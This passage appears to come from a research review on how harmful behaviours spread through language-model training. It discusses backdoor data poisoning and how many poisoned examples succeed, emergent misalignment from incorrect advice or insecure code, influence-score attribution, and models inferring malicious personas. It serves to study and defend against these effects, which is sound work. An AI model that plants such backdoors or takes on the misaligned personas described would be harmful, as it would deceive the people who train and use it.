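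The number of poisoned examples predicts a backdoor's success well only when the learning rate is fixed and the examples are spread evenly through training. When each batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total, possibly because it got fewer separate updates from them. Cutting the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth, which made each update smaller, raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of finetuning, enough clean training afterwards almost erased the backdoor.

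The trigger probably explains why the share of poisoned documents mattered so little. Clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't train the model to respond differently when the trigger appears. But the trigger also makes the result weaker evidence about how behaviors spread. The poisoned documents are the closest training context to any prompt with the trigger, so the nearest-context view can explain the attack's success just as well.

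### Incorrect answers among correct ones

The share of undesirable examples should matter more when their prompts are similar to those of desirable examples. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 medical questions, 250 of them with wrong answers, and nothing in a question indicates which kind of answer it will get. The model minimizes its training loss by giving wrong answers a probability of 25%. If developers add 9,000 correctly answered questions, that probability falls to 2.5%, although the number of wrong answers hasn't changed.

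In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) varied the share of incorrect answers in this kind of data. They finetuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples from code, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the examples correct. For finance, health and law, they ran separate experiments with obvious and subtle errors. They tested each model on questions from its training domain and on the general questions used to detect emergent misalignment.

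Answer quality and misalignment on general questions had different thresholds. In finance, health and law, answer quality rose sharply between 10% and 25% correct data and then leveled off, while performance in code improved more gradually. Ouyang and colleagues put the threshold for reliable behavior at 50% correct data. Misalignment on general questions became noticeable in finance, health and law only when less than 25% of the data was correct. In code, mixing correct and incorrect data had no effect on this misalignment.

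In their results, Ouyang and colleagues call the effects of 10% to 25% incorrect data insignificant, but in their conclusion they describe a dramatic drop at 10%. The first description fits their curves better. The curves use the original GPT-4o, without finetuning, as the point for 100% correct data, so the gap between 90% and 100% correct data includes any harm from finetuning itself.

The response is clearly nonlinear, but five mixtures are too few to distinguish a steep slope from a sudden jump. The sampling method may also have made it look steeper, because the researchers tested at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token. A model that has learned a 25% chance of a wrong answer will usually answer correctly at that setting, and one that has learned a 75% chance will usually be wrong. Sampling at a higher temperature might have shown a smoother change.

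Wang and colleagues also kept the training set at 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500) were incorrect, but with code, 75% (4,500) had to be incorrect. A feature inside the model that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while measured misalignment was still zero. The model may therefore change more gradually than the apparent threshold in its behavior suggests.

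Neither study can separate the effect of the number of incorrect examples from the effect of their share of the data, because each incorrect example replaced a correct one. A count also doesn't capture differences between examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selection of 5% of the harmful data produced a misalignment rate of only 20%, and another produced up to 60%.

Dubiński and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the other data matters. They tested mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, and when the chat made up just a tenth of the data, GPT-4o almost stopped giving misaligned answers to plain questions. The number and share of harmful examples had changed too little to explain such a large drop.

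### How often a fact must appear

Research on factual knowledge offers the longest record of how exposure affects learning. Earlier studies found that models answer questions about a person or thing more accurately when more of their training documents mention it. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined this effect with that of model size. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated system to check whether the references were real. They then fitted this formula to the results for 16 of the models:

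$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are estimated from the data. When $P$ and $S$ are both small, the model invents most references. Quality improves with each tenfold increase in $P$ or $S$ until it levels off near its maximum. A smaller model needs more appearances, so no single number is enough for every model.

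The formula explained 60% of the variation in quality across the 16 models, and 74% to 94% within individual model families. However, $S$ is only a stand-in for how often a topic appears in the training data, which Smith and colleagues didn't count. A topic with more published papers also has more facts to learn, so $S$ reflects both how often material is repeated and how varied it is.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) uses counts from the training data to study when a model comes to represent a relation between pairs of things as a linear map from one member of the pair to the other. Such a representation was very likely once the pairs had appeared together often enough on average, even early in pretraining. This suggests that the number of times the pairs appear together matters more than their share of the data, because in well-shuffled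 data the share stays about the same throughout training while the count keeps growing.

Two other studies found that the share can matter a lot. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with ordinary web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. It began to improve steadily only when the share passed 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost none of the facts when the share was 30% and about 80% of them when it was 40%.

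Gu and colleagues attribute this jump to the model's limited capacity. A small model can't store everything, so it reduces its loss most by learning the web text until the biographies are common enough that storing them helps more. A backdoor is a single association and needs far less space than a million or more facts, which may be why 250 documents were enough. Models also memorized more biographies when the researchers randomly removed some from the training data and let the rest appear more often. The exposure of each fact mattered here, since the models learned less from the same amount of biographical text when it covered more people.

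*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) found that a text's share of the training data has a more gradual effect. The researchers inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data up to 256 times each. For the same number of copies, a model with 8 billion parameters memorized less when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. This may be because the model forgets more between copies, which are further apart in the larger training set. In a smaller model, text inserted only during the first quarter of training was forgotten by the end, while text inserted only during the last quarter was easier to recover than text spread throughout.

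More training on the same documents can reduce factual recall. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a model with a billion parameters trained on the same documents for 100 rounds, and its recall peaked after three to five rounds and then collapsed. According to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models also used a fact more flexibly when they had seen it stated in varied ways than when they had seen the same statement repeated.

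### Whether exposures in different contexts add up

Most of these experiments tested models in the context where they had been trained. The test prompts used the same trigger as the poisoned documents, and the factual questions were about facts in the training data. The results show that exposure accumulates within a context. Under the total-exposure view, exposures from *different* contexts also add up.

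In the formula $r = g(\sum_i n_i)$, nothing depends on the new context, so a model should show the behavior equally often everywhere. That is plainly false. Models with a backdoor behave normally when the trigger is absent, and Li and colleagues found large differences between prompts in the same finetuned models. A more plausible version gives each new context $c$ its own curve:

$$r_c = g_c\left(\sum_i n_i\right)$$

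Some prompts leave more room for harmful answers than others, for example, so their curves could rise sooner. This version is still testable because it predicts that replacing 1,000 harmful medical examples with 1,000 harmful examples about car repair won't change the expression rate on questions about diet.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, ran a close equivalent of this test with facts in different languages. They invented 2,048 facts and inserted them into the pretraining data of bilingual models. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in one language and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in the other, in every combination. They then fitted the accuracy on questions in language A to the numbers of exposures in both languages:

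$$\text{accuracy}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

The ratio $\beta_B / \beta_A$ is the value of an exposure in language B relative to one in language A. If only total exposure mattered, it would be 100%. For English and Arabic, the estimated ratio, averaged over both directions, was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion.

The researchers also trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each used its own set of tokens. Exposures in one copy had no measurable value in the other, so differences in grammar or culture can't be the whole explanation. When they made the two versions of each token share half of their internal representation, the ratio rose to 82.7%. Exposures added up only when the model represented the two contexts in overlapping ways.

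These ratios are approximate because Gaber and colleagues fitted a straight line to a relationship that flattens as exposure grows. Behaviors may also transfer more easily than facts. The bilingual models predicted text slightly better than models trained on only one half of the data, so both languages contributed to some shared ability, and a habit such as flattery could be more like that ability than like an isolated fact.

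Even a change of format can prevent exposures from adding up. Wei and colleagues inserted multiple-choice questions from a reasoning test into a model's training data, then tested the model on the same questions in a fill-in-the-blank format. Accuracy fell as the number of copies increased, so a weighted sum of exposures would need to give those copies a negative weight.

The best evidence for total exposure in untrained contexts comes from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026). They trained Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a special tag as something it already knew. On statements left out of training, the original model did this 9% of the time. The rate was 65% after training on documents about 100 facts and 86% after 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in facts.

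But the test statements came from the same generator as the training facts, so a larger training set probably also contained closer matches. When Sutradhar and Roger used false facts from two public datasets instead, the behavior still became more common with more training facts, but the rates were lower. Either a separate curve for each source or an effect of distance could account for that gap.

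Emergent misalignment also grows with training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment on general questions usually rose roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell. When they trained on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, no schedule produced much less misalignment at the same loss. How much a model has learned may therefore be a better measure of exposure than the number of examples or updates. The schedule experiments all used the same dataset, so they couldn't show whether the source of the exposure matters.

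A model can also learn the trained behavior almost completely before the behavior spreads to other contexts. Schreiber and Goldstein finetuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code for about 40 updates. After 8 updates, the model had gained at least 93% of its eventual skill at writing such code, but it was not significantly more misaligned on other prompts than a model trained on secure code. Total exposure can explain this, but only if each context has its own curve and unrelated prompts need more exposure.

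For harmful behavior, Askin and colleagues' grid of topics and tasks comes closest to the test with medical and car-repair examples. Whether the test prompts shared a task with the training data generally mattered more than whether they shared a topic. Unless the training sets differed greatly in size, equal amounts of harmful data therefore had different effects on the same test prompts, depending on the data's topic and task. The more distant examples still had some effect, but they seem to count less than closer ones.

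## The view that every example counts in proportion to its similarity

If distant examples count, but less than close ones, a weighted sum is a natural way to describe how a behavior spreads. This view requires that researchers can measure each example's weight and that the examples' combined effect equals the sum of their individual contributions. Researchers can estimate the weights reasonably well, but the combined effect often differs from the sum.

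### Similarity in human judgment

Psychologists used sums of this kind decades before anyone finetuned a language model. In 1987, Roger Shepard proposed that when people learn that one thing has a certain consequence, they expect the same of other things to a degree that falls exponentially with distance from the first. This is the $e^{-d/h}$ curve in the weighted-sum formula. Researchers get the distances by arranging the stimuli on a map so that the ones people treat as similar lie close together. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) supports the proposal with judgments from 2,406 people on three sets of natural images.

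Some data fit a Gaussian curve instead, which in its simplest form is $e^{-d^2}$. Nosofsky (1988) reported this relation from experiments in which people identified and categorized stimuli. The shape of the curve determines how much a weighted sum resembles the nearest-context view. If two examples are at distances 1 and 3, the closer one counts about 7 times as much as the other on the exponential curve with $h = 1$, but about 3,000 times as much on the Gaussian curve, where the distant example hardly matters.

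Robert Nosofsky's *generalized context model* describes how people might turn similarity into decisions. They remember individual examples and classify a new item $x$ by comparing its total similarity to the examples in each category:

$$P(A \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} e^{-d_i/h}}{\sum_{i \in A} e^{-d_i/h} + \sum_{j \in B} e^{-d_j/h}}$$

*Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* also applies summed similarity to recognition. An item seems familiar if its total similarity to the remembered examples is high.

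Because the formula divides by the sum over all examples, a few similar harmless examples can outweigh many dissimilar harmful ones. Suppose category A contains 9,000 harmful training examples at distance 6 from a plain question, and category B contains 1,000 harmless ones at distance 1. With $h = 1$, the two sums are about 22 and 368, so the formula gives a harmful response less than 6% of the time, although 90% of the examples are harmful. The plain weighted sum has no term for harmless examples, so unlike the ratio, it can't explain why a small amount of harmless chat almost eliminated misaligned answers to plain questions in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

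In these psychological models, an example's weight can also change with what else a person learns. Nosofsky assumed that selective attention changes the distances between examples. Something similar may have happened in the language models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisoned fish recipes, where the sea became important because it distinguished harmful recipes from harmless ones.

*Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) explains how the exponential curve can arise from inference. A learner assumes that an example belongs to a region of things with the same consequence, but doesn't know the region's location, size or shape. Things closer to the example are more likely to be in the region. As the learner finds out which other things have the consequence, the curve should move toward the true probabilities. The weight of one example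 then depends on the others, which a formula with a fixed $h$ can't represent.

### Neural networks as sums over training examples

In machine learning, a *kernel machine* works much like these models of human memory. It compares a new input $x$ with each training input $x_i$, using a similarity function $K$ called the kernel, and adds up the results:

$$y(x) = b + \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i)$$

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that neural networks take approximately this form if they learn by gradient descent in small enough steps. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters $w$ to reduce the total loss $L$, which is a sum over the training examples. Each adjustment also changes the output for $x$, and the chain rule gives the rate of change:

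$$\frac{dy(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\; \nabla_w y(x) \cdot \nabla_w y(x_i)$$

The derivative $\partial L / \partial y_i$ measures how much a small change in the model's output on example $i$ would change the loss. If the loss is half the squared error, this derivative is the model's current error on that example. The dot product of the two gradients measures whether the outputs for $x$ and $x_i$ depend on the parameters in the same way. It is positive if changing the parameters to raise one output also raises the other.

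Summing these changes over training gives the kernel machine. The kernel $K$ is the accumulated dot product, $b$ is the output before training, and $a_i$ is the negative of a weighted average of the derivative.

Inputs can be close under this kernel even if they look very different. Domingos's example is the peaks of a sine wave, which can be arbitrarily far apart but are all close in gradient space. Similarly, a request to name a bird and a question about the number of US states could be close if the model answers both with parameters that encode a speaker's historical period.

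However, this theorem gives the weighted-sum view less support than it might seem to, because it also applies to models that have inferred a trait. Researchers studying how behavior spreads therefore can't use it to decide between the two views. Domingos notes that $a_i$ and $b$ depend on $x$, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine. The kernel depends on the parameters' path during training, and therefore on the whole training set. If developers removed 100 examples and retrained the model, the weights of all the other examples could change. The theorem divides a finished model's output into contributions from its training examples, but it doesn't predict the output of a model trained on different data.

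Prediction would be easier if the kernel stayed fixed throughout training, because researchers could calculate it in advance. In theory, it does in extremely wide networks, where researchers call it the *neural tangent kernel*. Language models sometimes come close. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues studied 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) and found that finetuning often behaved as if the kernel were fixed when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a related check on the larger LLaMA-3-8B.

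If the kernel also falls quickly as the distance between inputs grows, the closest examples determine the response, as *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) points out. The weighted sum then gives roughly the same predictions as the nearest-context view. But a language model's kernel may not follow the distance between texts.

Even with a fixed kernel, training examples don't contribute independently. Once a model has learned from one example, its error on a near-copy is small, so training on the copy changes the model little. If the model trains on both at once, the two examples split the influence that either would have had alone.

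### Deriving an influence score

An *influence score* estimates how a model's behavior would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard derivation, which calculates the effect on the parameters and then the effect on the behavior.

Let $\varphi(\theta)$ be a number that measures the behavior, such as the log-probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to a harmful answer in a new context. Let $\ell(z_i, \theta)$ be the loss on training example $z_i$, and $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ the average loss over all $N$ examples. Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize $\mathcal{L}$, so the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ is zero at $\hat\theta$.

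Now give one example, $z_m$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters move to a new point $\hat\theta(\epsilon)$, where the gradient of the new total must again be zero:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla \ell(z_m, \hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Because this equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ is also zero. At $\epsilon = 0$, that gives

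$$H\, \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z_m, \hat\theta) = 0 \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_m, \hat\theta)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$. This is the shift in the parameters. The chain rule converts it into a shift in the behavior:

$$\frac{d\varphi}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla\varphi^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_m, \hat\theta)$$

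Each example starts with a weight of $1/N$, so removing one means setting $\epsilon = -1/N$. The predicted change in $\varphi$ is then the influence score multiplied by $-1/N$.

The factor $-\nabla \ell$ is the direction in which the parameters would move to fit the example better. The factor $H^{-1}$ adjusts that movement for the rest of the training data, shrinking it in directions where a small change would sharply raise the average loss and enlarging it in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The factor $\nabla\varphi$ measures how sensitive the behavior is to each parameter.

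Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvatures of 4 and 0.5, and an example pushes equally on both, so that $-\nabla \ell = (1, 1)$. Dividing by the curvatures gives a shift of $(0.25, 2)$. The example therefore has an influence of 0.25 on a behavior that depends only on the first parameter and 2 on a behavior that depends only on the second. The second influence is eight times as large because the other training data constrain the first parameter more tightly.

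This calculation amounts to a measure of similarity. If $\varphi$ is the log-probability of a particular response in a new context, it is the negative of the loss on that response. Call the new context and response $z_{\text{new}}$. The score becomes

$$\nabla \ell(z_{\text{new}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_m, \hat\theta)$$

The score stays the same if the two examples are swapped. It is positive if learning either one would help the model produce the other, and close to zero if they are unrelated. Unlike $e^{-d/h}$, it can also be negative, which happens when the examples conflict. The gradients come from the trained model, so they reflect the features the model uses and not just the words in the examples. The score also depends on the size of the gradients, so an example the model still has much to learn from can have a large influence on many contexts.

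Other measures of similarity give different weights. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods of ranking training examples across five tasks and seven finetuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or overlapping words. Agreement was moderate between methods that used the same kind of information, but generally low between those that used different kinds, where it varied by task.

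Influence scores are only estimates. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, which *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) calls unrealistic in practice. Researchers also have to approximate $H^{-1}$, because large models have too many parameters to calculate it exactly. The best check is to remove the examples, retrain the model and see whether its behavior changes as predicted.

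### Why influence scores add up and examples don't

To score a group of examples, researchers usually add the scores of its members. The derivation seems to justify this, since giving a whole group $S$ extra weight simply replaces one gradient with a sum of gradients:

$$-\nabla\varphi^\top H^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} \nabla \ell(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

But this result relies on the linear approximations that doubling the extra weight doubles the shift in the parameters, and that doubling that shift doubles the change in behavior. Heo and colleagues stress that additivity comes from these approximations and is not a property of actual retraining.

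The weighted-sum formula $r = g\left(\sum_i n_i e^{-d_i/h}\right)$ allows for diminishing effects, because $g$ can level off so that the thousandth example raises the expression rate less than the tenth. A more serious problem would be two groups of examples with the same sum but different effects, because $g$ would give both the same rate whatever its shape.

Near-duplicates create this problem. Suppose a model has two parameters, each 1 unit short of its ideal value, and its loss on the task we care about is half the squared distance from the ideal, or $\frac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2) = 1$. Example A and its near-copy A′ would each move the first parameter 0.4 units toward its ideal value, and example C would move the second parameter by the same amount. Each example has a first-order score of 0.4.

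| Examples added | Sum of scores | Correction | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| A and A′ | 0.80 | −0.32 | 0.48 |
| A and C | 0.80 | −0.16 | 0.64 |

Both pairs have a summed score of 0.80, but A and C reduce the loss by a third more than A and A′ do. After A, the near-copy A′ reduces the loss by only 0.16, half as much as it would alone.

The correction in the table is the one that Heo and colleagues propose. They keep the straight-line approximation for the parameters but add a second-order term for the effect on the target $f$, such as a loss that developers want to reduce. If $u_i = H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z_i, \hat\theta)$ and $u_S$ is the sum of these vectors over the group, adding the group changes the target by approximately

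$$-\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_S^\top H_f\, u_S$$

The matrix $H_f$ contains the second derivatives of the target. Expanding the last term gives one contribution, $\kappa(a, b) = u_a^\top H_f u_b$, for every pair of examples. Two examples that shift the parameters in similar ways have a large positive $\kappa$, and two that shift them in opposing ways have a negative one. Heo and colleagues show that in classification tasks, similar examples with the same label tend to be redundant, while similar examples with different labels reinforce each other by clarifying the class boundary.

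The correction still assumes that every copy moves the parameters by the same amount. With five copies of A, the simple sum predicts that the loss will fall by 2.0 from a starting value of 1.0, which is impossible. The corrected formula predicts no fall, because five equal steps would overshoot the first parameter's ideal value by as much as the parameter originally fell short. In real training, the error shrinks as the model learns, so later copies move the parameters less. The pairwise correction is therefore more useful for modest overlap than for hundreds of repetitions.

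Tailor and colleagues handle redundancy differently. They measure how much more uncertain a model would be about a test question without a given group of examples. In their practical version, they select examples one at a time, choosing whichever removes the most remaining uncertainty. A near-copy of one already selected scores poorly because it removes very little.

### Testing the sum by retraining

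Heo and colleagues tested how much these interactions matter by removing groups of training examples, retraining from scratch and measuring the change in test loss. They did this for six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to a small image classifier. The rank correlation between summed influence scores and the true changes was strong for a simple digit-recognition model but close to zero in the harder cases. The pairwise correction raised the correlation in every case, by up to 0.67.

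The researchers chose groups of similar examples because they expected the simple sum to fail on them. The sum would probably do better on a random group, which would contain fewer near-copies. But developers who removed all the training data from one context would also be removing a group of similar examples.

Heo and colleagues then used the scores to choose finetuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, they selected 13,534 examples, or 5% of a pool of about 270,000, and finetuned the model on them. The table shows the model's results on four of the tasks and the average for all seven. GSM8K and AQuA test mathematics, HellaSwag tests common sense, and SQuAD tests reading comprehension.

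| Method of selection | GSM8K | AQuA | HellaSwag | SQuAD | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| Highest influence scores | 19.4 | 20.6 | 48.7 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| Influence with pairwise correction | 52.7 | 30.9 | 63.4 | 79.9 | 66.9 |
| Most similar internal states | 58.4 | 24.7 | 52.2 | 57.6 | 61.1 |

Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random on six of the seven tasks. Adding the pairwise correction to the same pipeline raised the average result by almost 10 points, so ignoring redundancy was probably the main problem. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, small selections of the highest-scoring examples included only a few of the ten digits.

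On GSM8K, choosing the examples most similar to the task worked best. The researchers suggest this is because its problems are so uniform, with short descriptions, elementary arithmetic and whole-number answers. When the test covers a narrow context, the closest data may be enough, and variety matters less. However, these experiments measure skills, and an unwanted habit might need less variety in its training data than a skill does.

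*Datamodels* test additivity without using gradients. Researchers divide the training data into groups, train models on many different combinations of these groups, and fit a formula that predicts the result from the combination. A linear datamodel gives each group a fixed contribution, like a plain sum:

$$v = c_0 + c_1 z_1 + c_2 z_2 + \dots$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if group $j$ is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. This formula can't describe two groups that teach the same fact. Suppose either group alone raises accuracy from 0 to 1. The best linear fit gives an accuracy of 0.25 with neither group, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. The exact formula, $z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2$, has an interaction term. If the model needs both groups to answer correctly, the exact formula is $z_1 z_2$.

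With many groups, the number of possible interaction terms becomes enormous. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, use a compact mathematical form that can represent interactions among many groups without estimating each term separately. They tested it on small transformers that learned to combine three arithmetic steps, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. They split the training data into 24 groups, some of which taught the same step. With results from 512 combinations of groups, the linear datamodel had a normalized squared error of 0.687, and the better of their two versions of the compact form had an error of 0.148. Doubling the number of combinations reduced the linear error only to 0.669, so the linear formula limited accuracy more than a shortage of data did.

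Heidari and colleagues designed that task to contain strong interactions. When they finetuned Qwen2-7B on different combinations of facts about sport and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variation in the results. The new method explained 67%, and an average of several versions of it explained 73%. On a news classification task, the best method depended on how many combinations they had tested. Adding up separate effects is therefore a useful first approximation in some ordinary finetuning, but it can be very inaccurate when groups repeat or depend on one another.

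### Unequal examples of bad advice

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* applies these tools to emergent misalignment. Gonçalo Paulo and his colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, finetuned models, mostly the open model OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 examples from each of three datasets of wrong advice about cars, careers and education. They asked the finetuned models 44 questions, ten times each, and had another language model score the answers for alignment from 0 to 9, with scores below 3 counted as misaligned. Before finetuning, more than 95% of the answers counted as aligned.

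The researchers measured influence on misalignment by comparing better- and worse-aligned answers to the same question. This canceled out features the answers shared, such as being in English or giving advice. They estimated each training example's influence on the difference, removed different parts of the data, and retrained the model 12 times for each removal.

After training on all the career advice examples, the misalignment rate was about 45%. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed it. Removing the most influential 20% reduced it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to nearly 55%. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of updates constant made almost no difference, so shorter training doesn't explain these results.

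The researchers also trained models on small parts of the data. A random 5% of the examples, or about 295, produced slightly more misalignment than the full set. With 1%, or 59 examples, the model became only slightly misaligned. But the batch size was 16, so 59 examples gave the model only about four updates, compared with 19 for the 5% sample and 369 for the full set. When the researchers repeated the most influential 1% to match the full set's number of updates, it produced most of the full set's effect. The least influential 1% barely raised the misalignment rate even when repeated.

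The model therefore needs enough updates to learn the behavior, but beyond a few hundred examples, more of the same data doesn't increase misalignment. A weighted sum can explain this plateau if $g$ levels off, but it has more trouble with the other results, as this table shows by comparing it with a simple average. The plain sum gives each harmful example a fixed, positive weight. The average is the mean of the examples' weights, assuming the model gets enough updates.

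| Training data | Observed misalignment | Plain sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% removed | Almost unchanged | Same or lower | Same |
| Most influential 20% removed | Lower | Same or lower | Lower |
| Least influential 20% removed | Higher | Same or lower | Higher |
| Random 5% only | Slightly higher | Same or lower | Same |

In a plain sum, removing an example can raise the total only if its weight is negative. If the least influential examples had negative weights, training on them alone should make the original model less misaligned. Instead, training on the least influential 5% produced a misalignment rate of about 20%, far above the original model's. A sum with fixed weights can't produce both results, because the same examples raise misalignment on their own but lower it when stronger examples are present.

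The average fits the direction of these results better, and it can be used to roughly predict the rate that each group of examples would produce on its own. If the overall rate is 45% and removing the top fifth lowers it to 40%, the top fifth alone should produce about 65%. If removing the bottom fifth raises the rate to 54%, the bottom fifth alone should produce about 9%. In a separate test, the researchers trained models on one tenth of the data at a time. The most influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points above that of a random tenth, which is close to the prediction. The least influential tenth was only about 20 points below, so weak examples produce a considerably higher rate on their own than the average suggests.

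Some of these differences reflect how well the model learned to give bad career advice. Training on the least influential 20% reduced the rate of bad answers to career questions from about 95% to just under 80%. Influential examples may therefore be better at teaching the trained behavior as well as at making it spread.

Harmfulness alone doesn't explain which examples matter most. Removing the 20% that WildGuard, a safety classifier, scored as most harmful had no significant effect, and removing the 20% it scored as least harmful raised the misalignment rate only to about 47%. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and obviously wrong. One was advice to explain a gap in employment by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential was a suggestion that an engineer with 14 years of experience take a beginners' course. Both are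 bad career advice, so a similarity measure based on topic would give them similar weights.

The most influential examples also differed between models. On car advice, the rank correlations between most models' scores were between 0.3 and 0.6, and on career and education advice, some were negative. Training the same model with different random seeds gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering a model's training data generally worked better with its own scores than with another model's. The weights in a weighted sum therefore depend on the model, so a single measure of distance between texts can't supply them for all models.

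Within one model, by contrast, the ranking hardly depended on which questions the researchers used to calculate it. They divided the 44 questions into everyday advice, safety, and the model's views and personality. The examples that most influenced answers about the model's views also most influenced answers about safety, and calculating the scores from the matching type of question helped only slightly. If influence mainly reflected similarity to the new context, the most influential examples should have differed between types of question. However, all the training examples in each test came from one domain, so their distances from any question may not have varied much. Mixing domains would be a stronger test, because examples of car advice and career advice could then differ in which answers they influenced most.

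## The view that the model infers a shared trait or rule

On the shared-trait view, the same examples of bad advice mattered most for different types of question because such examples change what kind of speaker the model imitates, and the speaker's character affects every answer.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) state this view in its most general form in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of speakers, from real people to fictional villains and robots, and doing this well requires some representation of their personalities and goals. Later training refines one of these characters, the assistant. To predict the effect of training on a response y to a prompt x, Marks and colleagues ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" The training should make the assistant more like that character.

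Someone who hides a security hole in a stranger's code may well be malicious, so training on such code should make the assistant more malicious in general. Marks and colleagues explain inoculation prompting in the same way, since writing such code when the user asks for it shows only that the assistant follows instructions. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The nearest-context view can also explain why inoculation prompting works, because the added instruction makes the training prompts less like ordinary ones, but total exposure can't, because the number of harmful examples stays the same.

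### Old bird names

The bird-name experiment, which Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported in December 2025, is harder to explain by closeness to the training context. Every training prompt was a request to name a bird species, and the model saw each of the 208 examples three times. After training, it gave the number of US states as 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

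Suppose a modern speaker would give an obsolete bird name one time in ten, and a 19th-century speaker always would. Each of the 208 examples then multiplies the odds in favor of the 19th-century speaker by 10, and all of them together multiply the odds by $10^{208}$. But however many bird names the developers add, the odds between the 19th-century speaker and one who is old-fashioned only about birds don't change, since both would always use the obsolete names. Only other data could separate them, such as modern answers to questions about something else.

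Betley and colleagues suggest that the prior favors the broad persona because it is simpler for the model to represent. They cite work by Turner and colleagues on harmful medical advice, where a model that misbehaved only on medical questions needed larger parameter changes than a broadly misaligned one to fit the training data equally well. Nobody had made the same comparison for bird names. Betley and colleagues also point out that such brief finetuning probably changes the model's representations little.

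Related datasets had similar effects. A model trained to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another, trained to name only Israeli dishes, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. In that model, features related to Israel in general became more active, but features related to Israeli food didn't.

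Their hardest case for the other three views involves the Terminator, a robot who kills in the first film, set in 1984, and protects in the sequels. The researchers finetuned a model only on the benevolent goals of the later Terminator. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the killer's goals. No finetuning example showed malevolent behavior or mentioned that year, so finetuning provided no close example to follow and no exposure to add up. The model had already seen text about the first film in pretraining. A defender of the weighted sum could count that text, but finetuning added a reason to apply it to the assistant.

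### Persona features inside the model

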